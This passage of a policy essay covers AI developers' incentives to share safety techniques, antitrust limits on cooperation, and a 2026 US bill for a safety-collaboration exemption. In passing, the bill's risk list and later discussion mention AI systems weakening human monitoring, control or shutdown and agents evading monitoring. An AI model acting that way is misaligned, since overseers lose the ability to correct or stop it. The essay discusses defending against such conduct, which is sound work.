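A does better by waiting if it expects B to publish, and by publishing if it expects B to wait. B faces the same choice, so each may wait in the hope that the other will act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

In the model's symmetric equilibrium, each developer publishes with 40 percent probability. Waiting then brings an average gain of 0.4 × 5 = 2, the same as publishing, so neither developer has a reason to change. The chance that nobody publishes is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent.

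Adding developers makes it more likely that nobody publishes. If *n* developers each gain *v* from publication and the publisher pays *c*, the chance that nobody publishes is (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). With six developers and the same figures, it rises to 54 percent, even though publication would save them a combined $30 million.

The outcome also depends on the publisher's costs and private benefits. If losing a selling point raised the cost to $6 million, neither A nor B would publish, although they would gain $10 million between them. If the publisher's improved reputation were worth more than $3 million, both would publish without waiting. A library's staff could help by writing entries from developers' notes and crediting contributors prominently.

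Developers could also agree to take turns publishing, or exchange techniques only with companies that contribute. Both solutions require agreements between competitors, so antitrust law applies.

### How antitrust law treats different kinds of cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts apply the *per se* rule to some agreements, such as price fixing, and condemn them without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

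| What developers do | Main antitrust question | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer publishes a filter recipe on its own initiative | Is there any agreement with a competitor? | Very low |
| Several developers privately exchange prompts that defeat their filters | Does the exchange reveal business plans or unfairly exclude competitors? | Usually low if they share only technical information |
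| Several developers agree to delay their next models | Are they restricting the supply of a product? | High |

In private joint testing in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most cooperation of this sort, including joint red teaming and the exchange of incident reports. Sharing unreleased models would be riskier, because a competitor could learn what a company plans to sell and perhaps when.

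A public library avoids part of this problem because small companies can read the same entries as large ones, and an editor can remove release dates and prices before publication. A private exchange between the largest developers lacks both protections unless its members add them.

Agreements to delay products are the most difficult. Felstead examines four ways of arranging a pause after a model fails a safety test:

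- **Each company decides for itself.** This raises little concern because there is no agreement.
- **The companies sign a contract to pause together.** A court might treat this as an illegal restriction on supply under the per se rule.
- **An independent auditor tells all of them when to pause.** Objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, but one company's failure would still halt its competitors' work.
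- **A law requires the pause.** Companies do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Companies may avoid even cooperation that the law allows, because a weak lawsuit can still be expensive to fight. Customers and competitors can sue, as can the government, and a private plaintiff who wins can normally recover three times the actual damages.

### The 2014 statement and proposals for reform

In April 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department, which both enforce federal antitrust law, addressed a similar worry in a joint statement. They said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures and ways to defend against an attack, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or business plans.

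Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, describes the statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and defensive techniques. But the statement leaves open whether developers can coordinate release dates or the pace of development. It is also easier to apply to some techniques than others. A rule for detecting an AI agent breaking into a network closely resembles the information the statement covers, while a method for training a model to be honest does not.

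The statement describes how the agencies enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive but are not bound by it, and a later administration can change the policy. In December 2024, for example, the agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

One of three reforms Felstead considers would expand the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. If the participants notify the government, plaintiffs can recover only their actual damages instead of triple that amount. Jointly designing red-team tests would probably qualify already, but pauses in development probably would not. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with time limits and a review process.

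The second reform is an *antitrust exemption*, which shields specified cooperation between competitors from competition law. A 2015 cybersecurity law already exempts exchanges of information about threats and defensive measures. The third reform is new guidelines from the agencies, with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Guidelines would be quicker than legislation, but wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

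The existing research law may be enough for developers who want to build a library together, provided they sign a contract and keep to research and testing. They would have a stronger case for a new exemption if they also wanted to delay products, or to exchange warnings before they had time to sign one.

### The proposed exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create such an exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would cover the potential for AI to do any of six things:

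1. Fall into the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or be developed by them, in a way that seriously threatens US national security. This includes *distillation*, which means training a copy on another model's answers.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, such as the power grid, with serious consequences for security or public health.
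4. Substantially weaken the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. Improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about these risks if they acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose, though "exclusively" permits an insubstantial amount of other use. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The bill would not allow companies to use these exchanges to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.

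Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Before doing so, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for approval. The public could not see the notice, so customers might not know why a product was late.

The exemption would be an *affirmative defence*, so companies that were sued would have to prove that they had probably met its conditions. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Cooperation might increase them if American companies delayed a defensive tool while a hostile government developed a similar one for attacks.

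A House version would give the FTC a larger role. Representative Bob Latta offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Companies would have to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General before a delay, and either could seek an injunction against companies that acted in bad faith or unreasonably harmed competition.

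### Whether the exemption covers safety techniques

The sponsors mainly describe the bill as a way to share information about threats. Their announcement, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat Chinese Espionage* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), emphasises the theft and copying of American models, but it also mentions defensive measures and quotes a Google executive who hopes to collaborate on standards and benchmarks.

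The U.S. Senate bill is worded broadly enough to cover many techniques. Its permitted security purposes include preventing or mitigating a covered risk, and "assistance" includes software and data. Two developers could therefore exchange the code and training examples for a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons. They could probably also exchange a method for detecting an AI agent that tries to evade monitoring.

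A filter for messages that encourage self-harm would not qualify, nor would most methods for reducing discrimination or flattery. A training method that made a model both easier to control and more useful to customers would be a borderline case. A company that received the method for safety reasons and then used it mainly to improve a product could lose its protection.

The bill suits private exchanges better than a public library. A library's editors can't check that every reader has internal controls, but a developer that publishes independently has little need for an exemption. The bill could still protect the conversations in which developers decide what to contribute, as long as they discuss covered risks. It would not protect developers from lawsuits over privacy, trade secrets or negligence, or from European Union competition law.

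The exemption was not law in early December 2026. Senators had secured a narrow version in the defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the bill (compared in Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

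Congress was still negotiating the final text on 1 December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add chip export controls. It is unclear whether the final bill will contain the antitrust exemption. If it doesn't, and Congress does not pass the separate Senate bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the exemption.

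### The dispute over a waiver

The bill attracted more attention after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow AI development together. He wanted the government to mediate their discussions "or at least enable" them, and to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

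OpenAI did not think it needed a waiver to talk. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, revealed three days later that the company had been discussing AI safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The companies may disagree less than they appear to, because talking about safety carries far less legal risk than agreeing to slow down.

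Ferguson was hostile to the request. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he objects to companies seeking an exemption alongside new regulations that could keep competitors out. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Mondaq quotes him as saying the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies were trying to protect their position.

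The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that nobody had asked for a meeting. Nylen (2026), in *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*, reports that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption. Koenig describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had called his waiver narrow.

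Smaller companies had reason to worry about being left out. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The Senate bill would let small companies join private exchanges but would not require anyone to include them. Publishing the techniques members exchange would address part of this objection, but it would not give small companies a say in any agreement to slow down.

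Private plaintiffs acted before the government did. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They will have to show that the public statements amounted to an agreement. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the case raises the question of where safety collaboration ends and an illegal restriction on innovation begins.

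The Senate bill would probably not have helped the companies if they had made such an agreement through public statements alone, because it requires written notice to the Justice Department first. The bill would be more useful for a planned delay with a specific reason, such as waiting until every developer has fixed a newly discovered weakness.

Former officials from the previous administration also doubted that an exemption was needed. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, according to Mondaq. This is reassuring for a library of techniques, but a former official's opinion can't protect a company from a lawsuit. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or existing law is enough.

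Updated antitrust guidance may therefore be the best first step for a library. The agencies could state plainly that developers may exchange filters, tests and training methods if they leave out commercial plans. This would not require the agencies to decide whether to permit a slowdown, which is a much harder question.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Governments could also overcome the waiting problem by requiring every large developer to publish. Existing rules do this for safety policies but not for reusable techniques:

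| Rule | What developers must publish | Must they publish reusable techniques? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A safety framework | No |
| The EU Code of Practice, which companies choose to sign | Summaries of their frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | No |

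Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and applies mitigations. It could satisfy this requirement by explaining that it filters requests about biological weapons and tests the filter before each release. It would not have to provide the code, the training examples or instructions detailed enough for another company to build the filter. It can also remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or its own security.

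SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Officials could learn from these reports which safeguards are failing, but the laws do not require developers to publish a fix that others can use.

Companies that sign the EU code send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the summaries they publish can leave out commercially sensitive information or anything that would make a safeguard less effective. Regulators may therefore learn about a useful technique that other developers never see.

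A stronger law could, for example, require developers to publish their methods for testing safeguards but let them keep the most sensitive test questions private. Each company would know that its competitors had to contribute too. But a company with a valuable technique would still have an incentive to write the vaguest description the law allowed, so someone would have to check that an outside engineer could use the description.
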